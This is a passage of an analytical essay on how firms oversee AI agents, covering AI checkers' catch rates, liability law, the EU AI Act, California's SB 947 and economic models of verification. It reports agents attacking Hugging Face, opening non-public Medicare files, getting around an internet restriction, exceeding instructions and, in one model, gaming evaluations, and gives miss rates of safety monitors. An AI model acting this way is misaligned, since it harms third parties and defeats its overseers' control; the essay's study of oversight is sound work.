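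According to an explainer on Meta's *RADAR* system, it has automatically reviewed more than 535,000 code changes. Developers reversed these changes one-thirteenth as often as normal changes, and the changes caused incidents one-fiftieth as often. But only changes that pass every safety filter qualify, so they would probably have caused fewer problems whoever reviewed them. The figures suggest that Meta is good at picking out safe changes, but they don't compare its AI reviewer with a person reading the same code.

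### Automatic approval of agents' actions

Coding agents can also interrupt people to ask permission for individual actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can send these requests to a second AI agent instead. In an illustrative example from inside OpenAI, Codex takes 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stay within a restricted area where it needs no permission. The second agent approves 713 of the other 720 and rejects 7. Codex finds a safer alternative to 4 of the rejected actions, and the remaining 3 go to a person. If each request took a person half a minute, approvals would take 90 seconds instead of six hours.

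This increases fan-out, but the firm still has to check the finished work, and nobody sees the 713 approved requests. In a test using artificial examples of agents going further than their users wanted, the checker blocked 90.3 per cent, so about one in ten would have gone ahead.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares a similar checker with people. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, in each session, replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6 per cent of these commands, and the checker blocked 89 per cent. The testers blocked about 17 per cent early in a session but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic sells the checker, so it has an interest in the result. The testers also had no systems of their own at risk, and employees protecting their firm's data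 might be more careful.

The same experiment shows how little a second check can add. People blocked only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the checker allowed, so stopping any command that either one blocked would have raised the catch rate from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. These counts imply a correlation of 0.09 between the checker's misses and people's. This is weak evidence of independence, because people missed dangerous commands so much more often than the checker that the correlation could not have exceeded 0.14, even if they had missed every command that it missed.

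Requiring two AI checks to agree before blocking an action reduces false alarms but misses more real problems. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version of its checker in which a fast filter wrongly flagged 8.5 per cent of harmless actions. A slower check then reviewed the flagged actions and blocked only those it also flagged. This cut false alarms to 0.4 per cent, but the miss rate for real cases of agents exceeding their instructions rose from 6.6 to 17 per cent. Because the test included only 52 such cases, the true miss rate with both checks could plausibly be between 9 and 30 per cent. Anthropic advises against using the checker as a substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

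### False confidence and easy checking

Catalini and colleagues argue that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence. A checker lets a firm record more of its work as verified, but if the checker fails in the same ways as the agents, errors can increase without showing up in the records. The measurements of shared errors support the claim about false confidence, since a firm that wrongly assumes its checkers are independent will underestimate how many errors they miss. They do not show that adding a checker makes work worse. That would happen only if people became less careful and, as a result, missed more additional errors than the checker caught.

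The opposing case is that finding a fault is often easier than producing work without faults. Trębacz and colleagues point out that writing a correct change to a program may require a broad search, while showing that it is wrong may need only one well-chosen test. When they limited OpenAI's reviewer to a small fraction of the computation used to write the code, it still found a large share of known serious bugs. However, those bugs were known because an earlier AI reviewer had flagged them and people had confirmed its comments. The test therefore left out bugs that the earlier model had missed, and the newer reviewer might miss many of the same ones.

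Easy checking works best when the result does not depend on a model's judgement. Catalini and colleagues give the example of mathematical proofs, which someone can verify without knowing how the AI found them. There is no reason to expect a program that checks each step of a formal proof to miss the same errors as the model that wrote it. Likewise, an accounting system can add up a ledger, and a test suite can run a program. People may then need to review only the failures, although someone still has to decide whether the proof, ledger or tests cover what the firm cares about.

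AI checking is more likely to create false confidence when the work is a market forecast or a strategy paper. A checker can verify the arithmetic and the quotations, but its assessment of the argument may rest on the same sources and assumptions as the agent's. Tomašev and colleagues put open-ended research in this category and say that it needs either highly trusted agents or expensive, labour-intensive oversight. More AI judges would do little to reduce the number of people needed, because the judges' agreement would be weaker evidence than it appeared.

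Code review falls between these cases. When an AI reviewer reports a bug, an engineer can often confirm it quickly by running the program, so false alarms take little time to dismiss and the reviewer can find faults that people would have missed. When it reports nothing, the engineer has no such test and may have to read the code herself to know whether the code is correct.

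## What people are kept for: authority, liability and the power to stop

Even if agents and their AI checkers made almost no mistakes, a firm would still need some people. Someone must have the authority to decide whether to dismiss an employee or sign a contract, someone must answer for the work in court, and someone must be able to halt the agents. A person can do all of this while catching few errors, so the minimum number of people needed for these jobs does not fall as agents become more accurate.

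### A minimum that accuracy does not lower

Suppose a firm's agents produce 200 faulty results a week and each takes half an hour to fix, for a total of 100 hours of work. Agents that make a tenth as many faults would reduce that to 10 hours. But if the firm also wants someone on duty at all times who can stop the agents, it has to cover 168 hours a week, which takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each. Since the person on duty can also fix faults, the firm needs 4.2 people both before and after the improvement.

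A different minimum applies when a person has to confirm every decision of a certain kind, and it rises with the number of decisions. If a company makes 400 disciplinary decisions a year and each takes two hours to confirm, it needs 800 hours of human work a year, whether the AI is wrong once in ten cases or once in a thousand.

Firms can lower both minimums. They can run agents only during office hours, or have one engineer on call for several systems. Where the law allows it, a manager can approve a rule, such as automatic refunds up to $50, instead of approving each refund. A small firm might therefore need only part of one person's time.

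### Who answers for an agent

Courts have been unwilling to let a firm shift responsibility onto its software. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In another 2024 case, a US federal court allowed a claim to proceed against Workday, whose AI screened job applicants, on the theory that it had acted as the employer's agent. The court did not decide whether Workday had done anything wrong, but the ruling suggests that a supplier may be liable as well as the employer.

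Liability alone does not determine how many people a company should employ, because a claimant can sue a company with one director as easily as one with a thousand reviewers. The duty to take care creates the work for people. Blycha and colleagues argue that directors can no longer call harm from agents unforeseeable, because there are published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions. In their view, a responsible director could not authorise such an agent without limiting its authority and having a way to revoke it. They are promoting their own system for registering agents, so they have an interest in finding existing arrangements inadequate. But with or without their system, someone has to set those limits and decide when to revoke the authority.

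Some laws go further and reserve the decision itself for a person. A package of laws that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed on 30 September 2026 bars lawyers from handing core legal work such as drafting briefs to AI, according to *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026). AB 1979, signed the same day, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, PYMNTS reports in *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. Clinics would therefore still need doctors even if AI made better diagnoses.

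### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has the best-known rules on human oversight. Its Article 14 applies to AI systems classed as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider must supply such a system in a form that lets its overseers understand its capacities and limits, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. Under the remaining points, which activeMind.legal reproduces, overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

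Those duties concern how the provider designs the system. Article 26(2) separately requires the firm that uses it to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, as *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* explains. A junior employee who needs a director's permission to press the stop button would probably lack that authority.

Article 14 requires only what is "appropriate and proportionate", and sets no general number of overseers or minimum catch rate. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watchlist. However accurate the system is, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the Act allows exemptions in areas such as policing and border control.

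Much of the work firms give to agents falls outside these rules. *Regulating AI Agents* explains that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. An agent is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if it is intended for use in one of eight listed areas, which include education and the administration of justice. An agent that ranks job applicants would generally be covered, while one that writes marketing copy would not.

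The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Council approved delaying the rules for stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027 and those for systems embedded in products to 2 August 2028. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the amendments were in force by the end of July. For stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, the delay is 16 months from the original date of August 2026.

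### California's law on dismissals

California's SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, is narrower than Article 14 but more specific about what a person must do. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies "primarily" on one, it must direct a person to corroborate the decision. If that person cannot corroborate it, or finds the system's output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output for the decision. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied on the system and that a person reviewed the decision. Newsom signed the law on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027.

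The required check can be weak because the final version of the bill lets the reviewer corroborate the decision from the same data that produced the output. In June, the bill still called for an "independent investigation", according to an analysis by the California Legislature. If an AI rates a warehouse worker as slow because her scanner is faulty, a manager who opens the scanner's log will see the same low figure and may confirm the mistake. The radiologists who treated an AI's reading of the same X-ray as independent evidence made a similar error. The law allows the manager to seek new evidence by interviewing a colleague or testing the scanner, but does not require it.

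The law also leaves "primarily" undefined, so an employer could claim that the AI was only one consideration. But once someone shows in a legal proceeding that the employer used such a system, the employer has to prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a firm dismissed 100 people without review and each dismissal counted as one violation, it would owe $50,000. Reviewing each case for an hour at $80 an hour would cost $8,000. A public prosecutor can also ask a court for damages and an order to stop the practice.

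Newsom vetoed a broader bill in 2025. It would have covered hiring, promotion and most other employment decisions, as well as independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). In his veto statement, quoted by HR Dive, he objected to "unfocused notification requirements" for even innocuous tools. SB 947 therefore requires a human check when an employer uses AI to dismiss someone, but not when it uses AI to reject a job applicant.

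### Whether a required overseer does any good

Rules like these may do harm if people cannot do what the rules assume. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people are generally unable to perform the oversight expected of them, and that requiring it makes flawed systems look legitimate. For example, a welfare agency might win approval for an unreliable fraud detector by promising that a caseworker will check every accusation. If she cannot tell true accusations from false ones, her checks make the detector more acceptable but no safer. Before the agency adopted the detector, Green would require it to justify using the algorithm at all and to provide evidence that its form of oversight works.

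*The Human Oversight Fallacy*, a position paper on the EU Act, also criticises the law's assumptions about human judgement but treats oversight as a necessary safeguard. That view is defensible even if people catch few errors. The caseworker might notice that the detector had accused 10,000 people overnight and switch it off, and wrongly accused people would have someone to appeal to. These are good reasons to give an official the power to stop the system, but they don't justify telling the public that she has verified every case. Green's criticism still applies to that claim unless the agency has measured what share of errors she catches.

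Himmelreich (2026), in *Humans Out of the Loop*, argues that human oversight is a mistake when AI advises on decisions. People mistake difficult cases for easy ones, he says, and so follow the advice least when it would help most. He recommends that they commit in advance to deferring to the AI. Such a commitment could remove reviewers from individual cases, but a person would still need the authority to decide which cases it covered and when to end it, for instance after the supplier replaced the model.

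A third criticism is that firms let people intervene without giving them the means to know when they should. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer from the research institute Data & Society, argue that useful intervention depends on understanding the agent, seeing what it does and having control over it. They describe a test in a computational biology laboratory in which an agent compared how fruit flies moved with a light on and off. Its figures were within the permitted margin, but it had used one fly to represent the whole group. The researchers discovered this only when they reviewed how it had reached the result, so someone who could stop the agent but saw only its figures would have had no reason to do so.

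Even a complete record may not help a busy overseer. Passi and Singh cite an experiment in which five agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents, producing a log of 7,230 words. They want builders to highlight the signs that matter for the task, and firms to assign oversight only to people with enough time, training, authority and expertise. Their fieldwork covers one unusually careful setting, so it shows how oversight can fail there but not how often it fails elsewhere. If they are right, a firm that fills its minimum posts with untrained or overloaded staff has the required number of overseers but not the oversight they are meant to provide.

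Such a person may also end up taking the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the person nearest a failure absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the firm behind it, even if she had little control over what happened. In the Amazon case, for example, the company pointed to the engineer who had followed the agent's advice, but whoever maintained the outdated wiki and whoever let the agent rely on it could reasonably share responsibility.

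A firm can address this by matching a person's responsibility to her power. If she will answer for a system, she should be able to refuse to approve it, get the records she needs and halt it on reasonable suspicion. She also needs protection when her suspicion turns out to be wrong, because an employee who is punished for interrupting good work but not for approving bad work has good reason not to halt the system. Making nobody responsible would not solve the problem, because nobody may then feel entitled to stop the agents.

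### The power to stop in two incidents

A person can prevent an AI agent from causing harm only if she can notice the problem, decide what to do and shut the agent down in time. In two incidents in 2026, OpenAI noticed too late.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the likely attackers until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. Stopping the agents at that point could only have prevented further attacks.

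The delay was longer in the other case. An OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, on 18 June. OpenAI learned of it in August, at least 44 days later. The company had the authority to stop its agent throughout that time, but did not know the agent had opened the files.

OpenAI then used that authority much more broadly. On 18 August it announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around a restriction on internet access, and OpenAI stopped that run. It later said it would pause all other training, evaluation and operation involving tools for its most capable models, and resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. The Press Trust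 of India attributes this pause to the September incident, while the Associated Press links it to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer.

These pauses show that a company can halt its agents on a large scale when senior people decide to, but not that it would notice the next incident sooner, which depends on monitoring. More people on duty in June would have helped only if they, or an automatic alarm, had been watching the relevant records.

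An alarm that automatically pauses an agent can also make up for slow human reactions. If an agent can do serious damage in 10 minutes and the engineer on call takes 20 minutes to respond, the alarm can stop it in time, and the engineer then decides whether to restart it. This may let a firm keep people on call instead of having someone watch a screen all night. However, a false alarm at 3 a.m. leaves the agents idle until someone responds.

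The Hugging Face attack has also raised the question of who answers for a failure to monitor. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and had misled people about its safety. Blycha and colleagues report that the case follows several alleged cyberattacks, including the one on Hugging Face. The allegations have not been proven. The state sued OpenAI rather than the employee nearest the agents, so a moral crumple zone inside a firm does not necessarily protect the firm from outside claims.

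### Insurance and warranties

A firm can also arrange for someone else to pay for errors. For example, suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 jobs a year. If one job in a thousand goes wrong and costs $20,000, the company expects to lose $200,000 a year. Having people spend 15 minutes checking every job, at $80 an hour, would cost another $200,000. If they prevented half the losses, the checks and remaining losses would cost $300,000 in total. An insurer that charged 30 per cent more than the expected losses would cover them all for $260,000. Going without insurance would be cheaper on average, but the company might not survive an unusually bad year.

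Insurance pays for errors without preventing them, and it can make a firm less careful. To counter this, insurers commonly make the customer pay the first part of each loss. They can also charge less if a firm limits what its agents may do, keeps records and names someone who can stop the agents. Such a firm buys insurance and still employs people for oversight. The liability underwriters in Catalini and colleagues' model combine insurance and oversight in one job.

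With a warranty, the seller of an agent promises to pay or redo the work if the result falls below an agreed standard. The seller, who is best able to improve the agent, then bears the cost of failure. Buyers can also infer something about quality from a warranty, because the same promise costs more for a seller whose agent fails more often. If each failure costs $20,000, a full warranty costs the seller an average of $20 a job when one job in a thousand fails, but $200 when one in a hundred does. The warranty is worth less if the contract caps the payment at the price of the software or excludes cases where the customer gave unclear instructions.

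Insurers face a harder problem when many customers use the same model. If 1,000 insured firms each have a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million in a year, and their losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 10 claims a year and will rarely see more than 20. If the firms all use one model and a single fault affects them all, the insurer might have no claims for decades and then 1,000 at once, costing $1 billion. The average annual cost is $10 million in both cases, but the insurer needs far more money in reserve in the second. Insuring customers of several AI companies would only partly solve this, because different models tend to make the same mistakes.

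It may also be hard to establish who should pay. Blycha and colleagues note that current technical protocols can show that an agent had permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for its actions. Lawmakers could make the firm that deploys an agent strictly liable, meaning liable even if it took reasonable care. Blycha and colleagues argue that strict liability would discourage firms from using agents at all unless there were a practical way to manage and insure that risk.

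Insurance cannot replace the people the law requires. An employer in California might insure itself against wrongful dismissal claims, but from July 2027 it will still have to direct a person to corroborate any dismissal that relies primarily on AI. Insurance also cannot restore the privacy of medical records that an agent has disclosed.

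## How much oversight a firm should pay for

Once a firm has the people the law requires, it decides how much more checking to pay for. It can start by comparing the cost of the skilled time needed to check a single output with the losses that check prevents.

### When a check pays for itself

A firm should check an output when:

Error rate × catch rate × loss > cost of the check

Suppose an agent gets 5 per cent of its outputs wrong, a reviewer catches 60 per cent of the errors, and each error that gets through costs $1,000. Checking an output saves $30 on average, so a check that costs $20 is worth paying for. If a better agent gets only 1 per cent wrong, the same check saves only $6 and the firm should skip it. But the firm may then trust the agent with more important work. If an error in that work costs $10,000, the check saves $60 and is worth paying for again.

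If a check costs $20, the break-even error rate is 3.3 per cent when an error costs $1,000 and 0.33 per cent when it costs $10,000. When an error costs ten times as much, the agent's error rate has to be a tenth as high before the firm can stop checking.

The rule leaves out the correct outputs that reviewers wrongly override. Suppose a reviewer spoils 1 per cent of correct outputs this way, and each costs as much as any other error. With the 5 per cent agent, this reduces the value of a check by $9.50, so the check barely covers its cost. With the 1 per cent agent and $10,000 losses, a check prevents $60 of losses on average but causes $99. At those stakes, the $20 check is worth its cost only if the reviewer spoils fewer than about 0.4 per cent of correct outputs, or if her mistakes do less harm than the agent's.

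A firm also has to decide how long each check should take. The table assumes that a reviewer costs $60 an hour and finds the easiest errors first.

| Time spent | Cost | Catch rate | Loss prevented: 5% errors at $1,000 | 1% errors at $1,000 | 1% errors at $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | $10 | 35% | $17.50 | $3.50 | $35 |
| 20 minutes | $20 | 60% | $30 | $6 | $60 |
| 30 minutes | $30 | 72% | $36 | $7.20 | $72 |
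| 40 minutes | $40 | 78% | $39 | $7.80 | $78 |

The reviewer should continue checking only while the next ten minutes would prevent more than $10 of losses. The reviewer should therefore spend 20 minutes on the first agent, none on the second and 30 on the third. The third agent needs a longer check than the first even though it is five times as accurate.

All of this assumes the firm knows its error rate, and it has to check some outputs to learn it. Suppose an agent produces 10,000 outputs a month, errors cost $1,000 each, and an update raises the error rate from 1 to 10 per cent. The extra errors cost $900,000 a month. Checking 100 random outputs costs $2,000 and would typically turn up about six errors, compared with none or one before the update, so the firm would probably notice. A small sample can therefore be worth paying for even when a single check costs $20 and is worth only $6.

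Some checks cost the same however many outputs they cover. A test suite that costs $40,000 a year and catches a fifth of errors saves an average of $2 per output if 1 per cent of outputs contain an error that would cost the firm $1,000. The suite pays for itself once the firm's agents produce more than 20,000 outputs a year. In the model of Catalini and colleagues, a firm's best verification budget rises with the number of agents it deploys and with its liability for failures. It falls as agents follow their owners' intentions more closely.

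### Which supervisor should check which agent

When reviewers differ in skill, the firm also has to decide where to use the best ones. *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents* (Ray, 2025) models a designer who chooses how many AI agents to put on a job and how strongly to reward them. The agents use costly resources, and the designer cannot directly observe each one's actions. In a fuller version, the designer adds a supervisor, which can measure the agents' performance more accurately by spending more on monitoring. This supervisor is also an AI agent and needs a reward for monitoring, so the model does not directly describe a human manager.

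Ray finds that when conditions such as risk or resource costs change, the best number of agents changes but the best rewards do not. This result may be of limited use to firms that buy agents, because developers usually set an agent's rewards during training. But it suggests that the supervision ratio should vary from job to job, as Microsoft also expects.

Ray also finds it efficient to match the best supervisors with the best agents, because their qualities are complements, meaning that a better supervisor adds more when directing a better agent. Suppose a pair's output is the supervisor's quality multiplied by the agent's. Two supervisors have qualities of 0.9 and 0.5, and two agents have qualities of 10 and 4. Matching best with best gives a total output of 9 + 2, or 11, while the opposite pairing gives 3.6 + 5, or 8.6.

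The result can reverse when people check for errors, because a good reviewer has little to catch if the agent is nearly always right. Suppose one reviewer catches 80 per cent of errors and the other 40 per cent, while one agent gets 2 per cent of outputs wrong and the other 10 per cent. If every error costs $1,000 and each reviewer checks one output, the two reviewers prevent $88 of losses on average when the better reviewer checks the worse agent, compared with $56 when she checks the better one.

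But the better agent may do riskier work. If its errors cost $10,000 each, assigning the best reviewers to it prevents $200 of losses, while assigning them to the other agent prevents $160. A firm should therefore assign its best reviewers wherever the error rate multiplied by the loss per error is highest. In this example, they should review the better agent only if its errors cost more than five times as much as the other agent's.

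### Passing hard problems upward

Reviewers may themselves need someone to consult. Luis Garicano's *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000) provides the standard economic model of this, in which workers learn to solve common problems and pass rare ones to specialists above them. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee and Singh, 2026) summarises the model as saying that the number of layers and the span of control both depend on a trade-off between the cost of acquiring knowledge and the cost of communicating problems upward.

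Applied to AI agents, the span is:

Span = 1 ÷ (problems per agent per hour × share passed up × hours to solve each)

Suppose an agent handles four problems an hour and escalates 5 per cent of them to a supervisor, who spends 6 minutes on each. The agent then needs 0.02 hours of her time every hour, so she can support 50 agents. This is close to the fan-out calculation, with the supervisor's attention divided into separate requests. The estimate leaves out the queues that form when requests arrive together.

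With 1,000 such agents, the firm needs 20 supervisors. If a tenth of the problems they receive are too hard for them, and an expert needs half an hour for each, the firm also needs 10 experts in a second layer. The firm could instead train all 20 supervisors to solve these rarer problems, which would remove the second layer but might cost more. Each supervisor can oversee more agents when the agents solve more problems themselves or when the supervisor answers faster.

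The basic model assumes that workers recognise the problems they cannot solve, but an AI agent can confidently give a wrong answer instead of referring the problem to its supervisor. If the supervisor also checks one in ten of the answers that agents do not refer to her, at 3 minutes each, her span falls from 50 agents to about 26. The less reliably agents recognise their own limits, the less useful the basic model is for deciding how many supervisors to hire.

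Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs add AI to this kind of hierarchy in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*. When autonomous AI is basic, it takes over routine work and people move to solving the problems it cannot handle. Firms become smaller, and more decisions move up to the people at the top. When autonomous AI is advanced, it can do the specialist work, so people move towards routine work. Firms become larger, and workers settle more problems themselves. Firms in the model have at most two layers, so it is more informative about spans of control than about how many levels of management survive.

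In the second case, people do the routine work and ask an AI for help with the hard parts. This reverses the thin layer, in which a few people oversee many agents. Accuracy alone might make this arrangement efficient, but someone would still have to be responsible for the result.

As AI improves, spans may also widen at some stages and narrow at others. Banerjee and Singh report this finding from a 2025 model by Xu and colleagues, which distinguishes AI that replaces people from AI that assists them, and AI used by workers from AI used by experts. The span formula suggests one way this could happen. If a better agent passes 2 per cent of its problems to the supervisor instead of 5, she can support 125 agents. But if those problems are harder and each takes 20 minutes, she can support only about 37, fewer than before the agent improved.

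Banerjee and Singh's model predicts flatter organisations with wider spans of control. In the model, a firm gives a role to AI when that costs less than employing a person, including the expected cost of failures in each case. Their main assumption is that the cost of AI rises no faster with capability than the cost of a person rises with skill. They also spread the cost of developing an AI over everything it does.

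A fixed development cost can make a firm switch suddenly from people to AI. Suppose a person costs $95,000 a year, made up of $90,000 in employment costs and $5,000 in mistakes. An AI costs $30,000 a year in each role, made up of $10,000 to run and $20,000 in mistakes, plus a fixed $200,000 a year for development. If the firm has three identical roles, the AI costs nearly $97,000 for each, and the firm keeps its people. If it has four, the AI costs $80,000 for each, and the firm replaces them all. If each AI role also needs $30,000 of human supervision, the firm needs at least six roles before replacement saves money. Where failures are expensive enough, people remain cheaper even if no law requires them.

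Wider spans can remove whole layers of management. An organisation with 1,000 workers and a span of 10 needs 111 managers in three layers. With a span of 32, it needs 33 managers in two layers. Banerjee and Singh find that this can make middle managers especially vulnerable, but their finding describes what would minimise costs under their assumptions, not what firms have done. They also note that AI may handle routine information well and still fail on unfamiliar exceptions, which are often the reason a manager is there.

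### The cost-curve model

The models so far weigh costs and losses within one organisation. Catalini and colleagues ask what happens across the economy when agents become cheap much faster than checking does. Two formulas describe the costs of each task:

Cost to automate = complexity of the task ÷ (computing power × accumulated knowledge)

Cost to verify = reviewer's wage × time until the result is known ÷ reviewer's experience

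A firm automates a task when an agent costs less than a person's wage, and verifies the output when verification costs less than the firm's verification budget for that task. These two tests divide tasks into four zones.

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheaper to automate** | Safe industrial zone, such as a short program with good tests | Runaway risk zone, such as a huge program that nobody can read in full |
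| **Cheaper for a person** | Human artisan zone, such as a plumbing repair | Pure tacit zone, such as a decades-long research strategy |

More computing power moves tasks into the upper row but not into the left column. Suppose an economy has 100 equally important tasks and people can afford to verify 60 of them. At first, agents are cheaper than people for 40 tasks, 30 of which people can afford to verify. Later, agents are cheaper for 80 tasks, 50 of which people can afford to verify. Verified automation has grown from 30 tasks to 50, but unverified automation has grown from 10 to 30.

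Firms enter the runaway risk zone because others bear some of the losses. Suppose a person does a job for $200, an agent does it for $5, and an adequate check costs $250. The agent fails on one job in a hundred, causing $30,000 of harm each time, or $300 per job on average. If the firm pays for a fifth of that harm, the unchecked agent costs it $65 a job, $135 less than the person. But the full cost, including the harm others bear, is $305 a job. That is more than the person's $200, ignoring any mistakes the person would make.

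Competition also discourages checking. If customers cannot tell checked work from unchecked work, a firm that pays for checks has to charge more for something that looks the same. One firm's checks can also produce tools and safety knowledge that others use for free. Catalini and colleagues conclude that firms that bear only part of the losses will check too little, and they recommend strict liability, compulsory insurance and audit requirements.

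They call the resulting harm a "Trojan Horse" externality. Its size is the amount of agent work multiplied by the share that is unverified and by misalignment, which is how far the agents have departed from human intentions. If agents do 1,000 hours of work, 40 per cent of it is unverified and misalignment is 0.1, the externality is 40 hours. In the model, these hours use up resources that people could otherwise have consumed or invested.

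The model counts only verified work as productive. In the example, 600 hours are productive and 40 are harmful, and the remaining 360 hours, which are unverified, add nothing to output. This is too pessimistic for many firms. If an unchecked report is worth $200 when right, and one in a hundred causes a $1,000 loss, an unchecked report is still worth about $188 on average. The model overstates how much verification limits growth because it treats such work as worthless.

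### Whether human verification can scale

The model's central assumption is that human verification grows slowly because it depends on people's time and experience. Some earlier evidence fits this assumption. At the software company that doubled its output, the number of pull requests grew much faster than the number of reviewers. But the company chose to send less work through human review, and the share of changes it later reversed did not rise. Its experience therefore doesn't show that reviewers were unable to keep pace or that they needed to.

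The amount of human checking a firm needs is:

Outputs × share worth checking × time per check

If outputs rise 16-fold while the share worth checking falls to a quarter and each check takes a quarter as long, the firm needs no extra hours of checking. Automated approval like OpenAI's for Codex can greatly reduce that share. The gain is smaller if the automatic checker misses costly errors, because people then have to sample what it passes.

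Catalini and colleagues accept that verification can improve. Monitoring tools can shorten the time until a result is known, simulated practice can build experience, and records of where an output came from can make it quicker to check. They also accept that some outputs, such as mathematical proofs, are much easier to check than to produce. Their claim is therefore better read as a prediction that verification will improve more slowly than the cost of automation falls, unless society invests in improving verification. The model takes the growth of computing power, wages and verification budgets as given, so it cannot show which will be faster.

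In the paper's core model, the wage is fixed, so a more experienced reviewer lowers the cost of verification. In an extension, the wage rises faster than experience, so a more experienced reviewer costs more per check. For instance, if pay rises with experience to the power of 1.5, a reviewer with twice the experience works twice as fast but earns 2.8 times as much, so each check costs 41 per cent more. Hiring more experienced reviewers would then reduce the number of tasks the firm can afford to verify.

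Which version is right depends on the work. Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions suggests that ordinary tasks may not need the most expensive experts. But a rare specialist may be the only person who can spot a fault in an unusual contract or bridge design.

The formula also includes waiting time in the cost of oversight. A venture capitalist might review an investment in a week, but the cost covers the years until anyone knows whether it succeeded, because she is answerable for it throughout. That may describe her liability fairly, but the wait does not use up her working hours, because she can review other investments in the meantime. Slow feedback is more likely to lower her catch rate, since she has few chances to learn which of her judgements were wrong. Hiring more reviewers like her would do little to fix this.

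Experience may also decline if firms stop training juniors, and experts' corrections may become training data for the agents that replace those experts. Catalini and colleagues treat both effects as major reasons that verification slows.

### When firms share the losses

Catalini and colleagues conclude that a firm that escapes part of its losses always buys too little verification. Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, lets wages adjust in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) and finds that such a firm does not always buy too little.

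In the model, each firm hands its AI capacity to an agent whose objective includes both the firm's profit and a score on some unauthorised task, such as passing an evaluation without solving the problem it was meant to test. Capacity that the agent diverts to the score does no useful work. The owner knows the agent's objective but cannot directly enforce how the agent uses the capacity. The more capacity agents divert across all firms, the higher the chance of a shared loss that destroys part of the economy's output.

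Falling wages limit this diversion. If agents everywhere divert more, firms need fewer workers, and wages fall until everyone has a job again. Cheaper labour makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable, which gives agents a reason to return to it. But the prospect of a common loss encourages diversion, because the loss would reduce profits and leave the agents' scores unchanged.

Owners can also pay for verification that makes the score harder to earn by cheating. In software, this could mean hidden tests that the agent cannot prepare for. An owner who does this alone gets more useful work at current wages. But when all owners do it, useful production expands and wages rise, which makes AI work less profitable, and agents resume some of their diversion. Each owner therefore overestimates what verification will achieve. Pinter finds that if there were no common loss, a small coordinated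 cut in verification would make people better off.

With a common loss, verification has a further benefit that individual owners don't consider, because one firm's agents barely affect the total risk. This benefit may or may not outweigh the wage effect, so the model does not support the claim that every firm should spend more on verification.

The answer is clearer when firms pay for verification by buying less AI. Suppose each firm has 100 units of capacity and its agent diverts 10, which leaves 90 for useful work. If each firm cuts its capacity to 97 and spends the savings on verification that reduces diversion to 7, useful work is still 90, but total diversion has fallen by 30 per cent and a common loss is less likely. In Pinter's model, a small coordinated shift of this kind from the private optimum raises welfare if agents divert some capacity and the feedback from risk is not too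 strong. A single firm has no reason to make the shift alone, because almost all of the benefit of the lower risk goes to others.

The size of the gain is unknown. Pinter asked four large language models for plausible values and collected 12 sets of answers. At their central values, agents diverted between 1 and 6.6 per cent of capacity, and the yearly chance of a common loss was between 0.1 and 1.3 per cent. In two of 36 alternative scenarios, that chance was about 68 and 83 per cent. These figures rest on the models' guesses, and Pinter presents the exercise as exploratory. It shows how sensitive the results are to the inputs but does not measure the risk.

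The wage effect also depends on agents caring about profit. Cheaper labour would not bring an agent that valued only its score back to useful work. Pinter also assumes that the total supply of labour is fixed, so firms that expand must bid up wages. If they could hire unemployed workers instead, wages would rise less and the argument for cutting verification would weaken.

In Catalini and colleagues' model, verification is limited by people's time and experience, which money cannot quickly expand, whereas in Pinter's model a firm can always buy more verification, although each addition costs more than the last. The externalities also differ. In Catalini and colleagues' model, unverified work drains resources in proportion to its volume, and firms bear only part of the loss. Pinter's model assumes that a firm fully expects to suffer if a common loss occurs but ignores its own small contribution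 to the chance of one.

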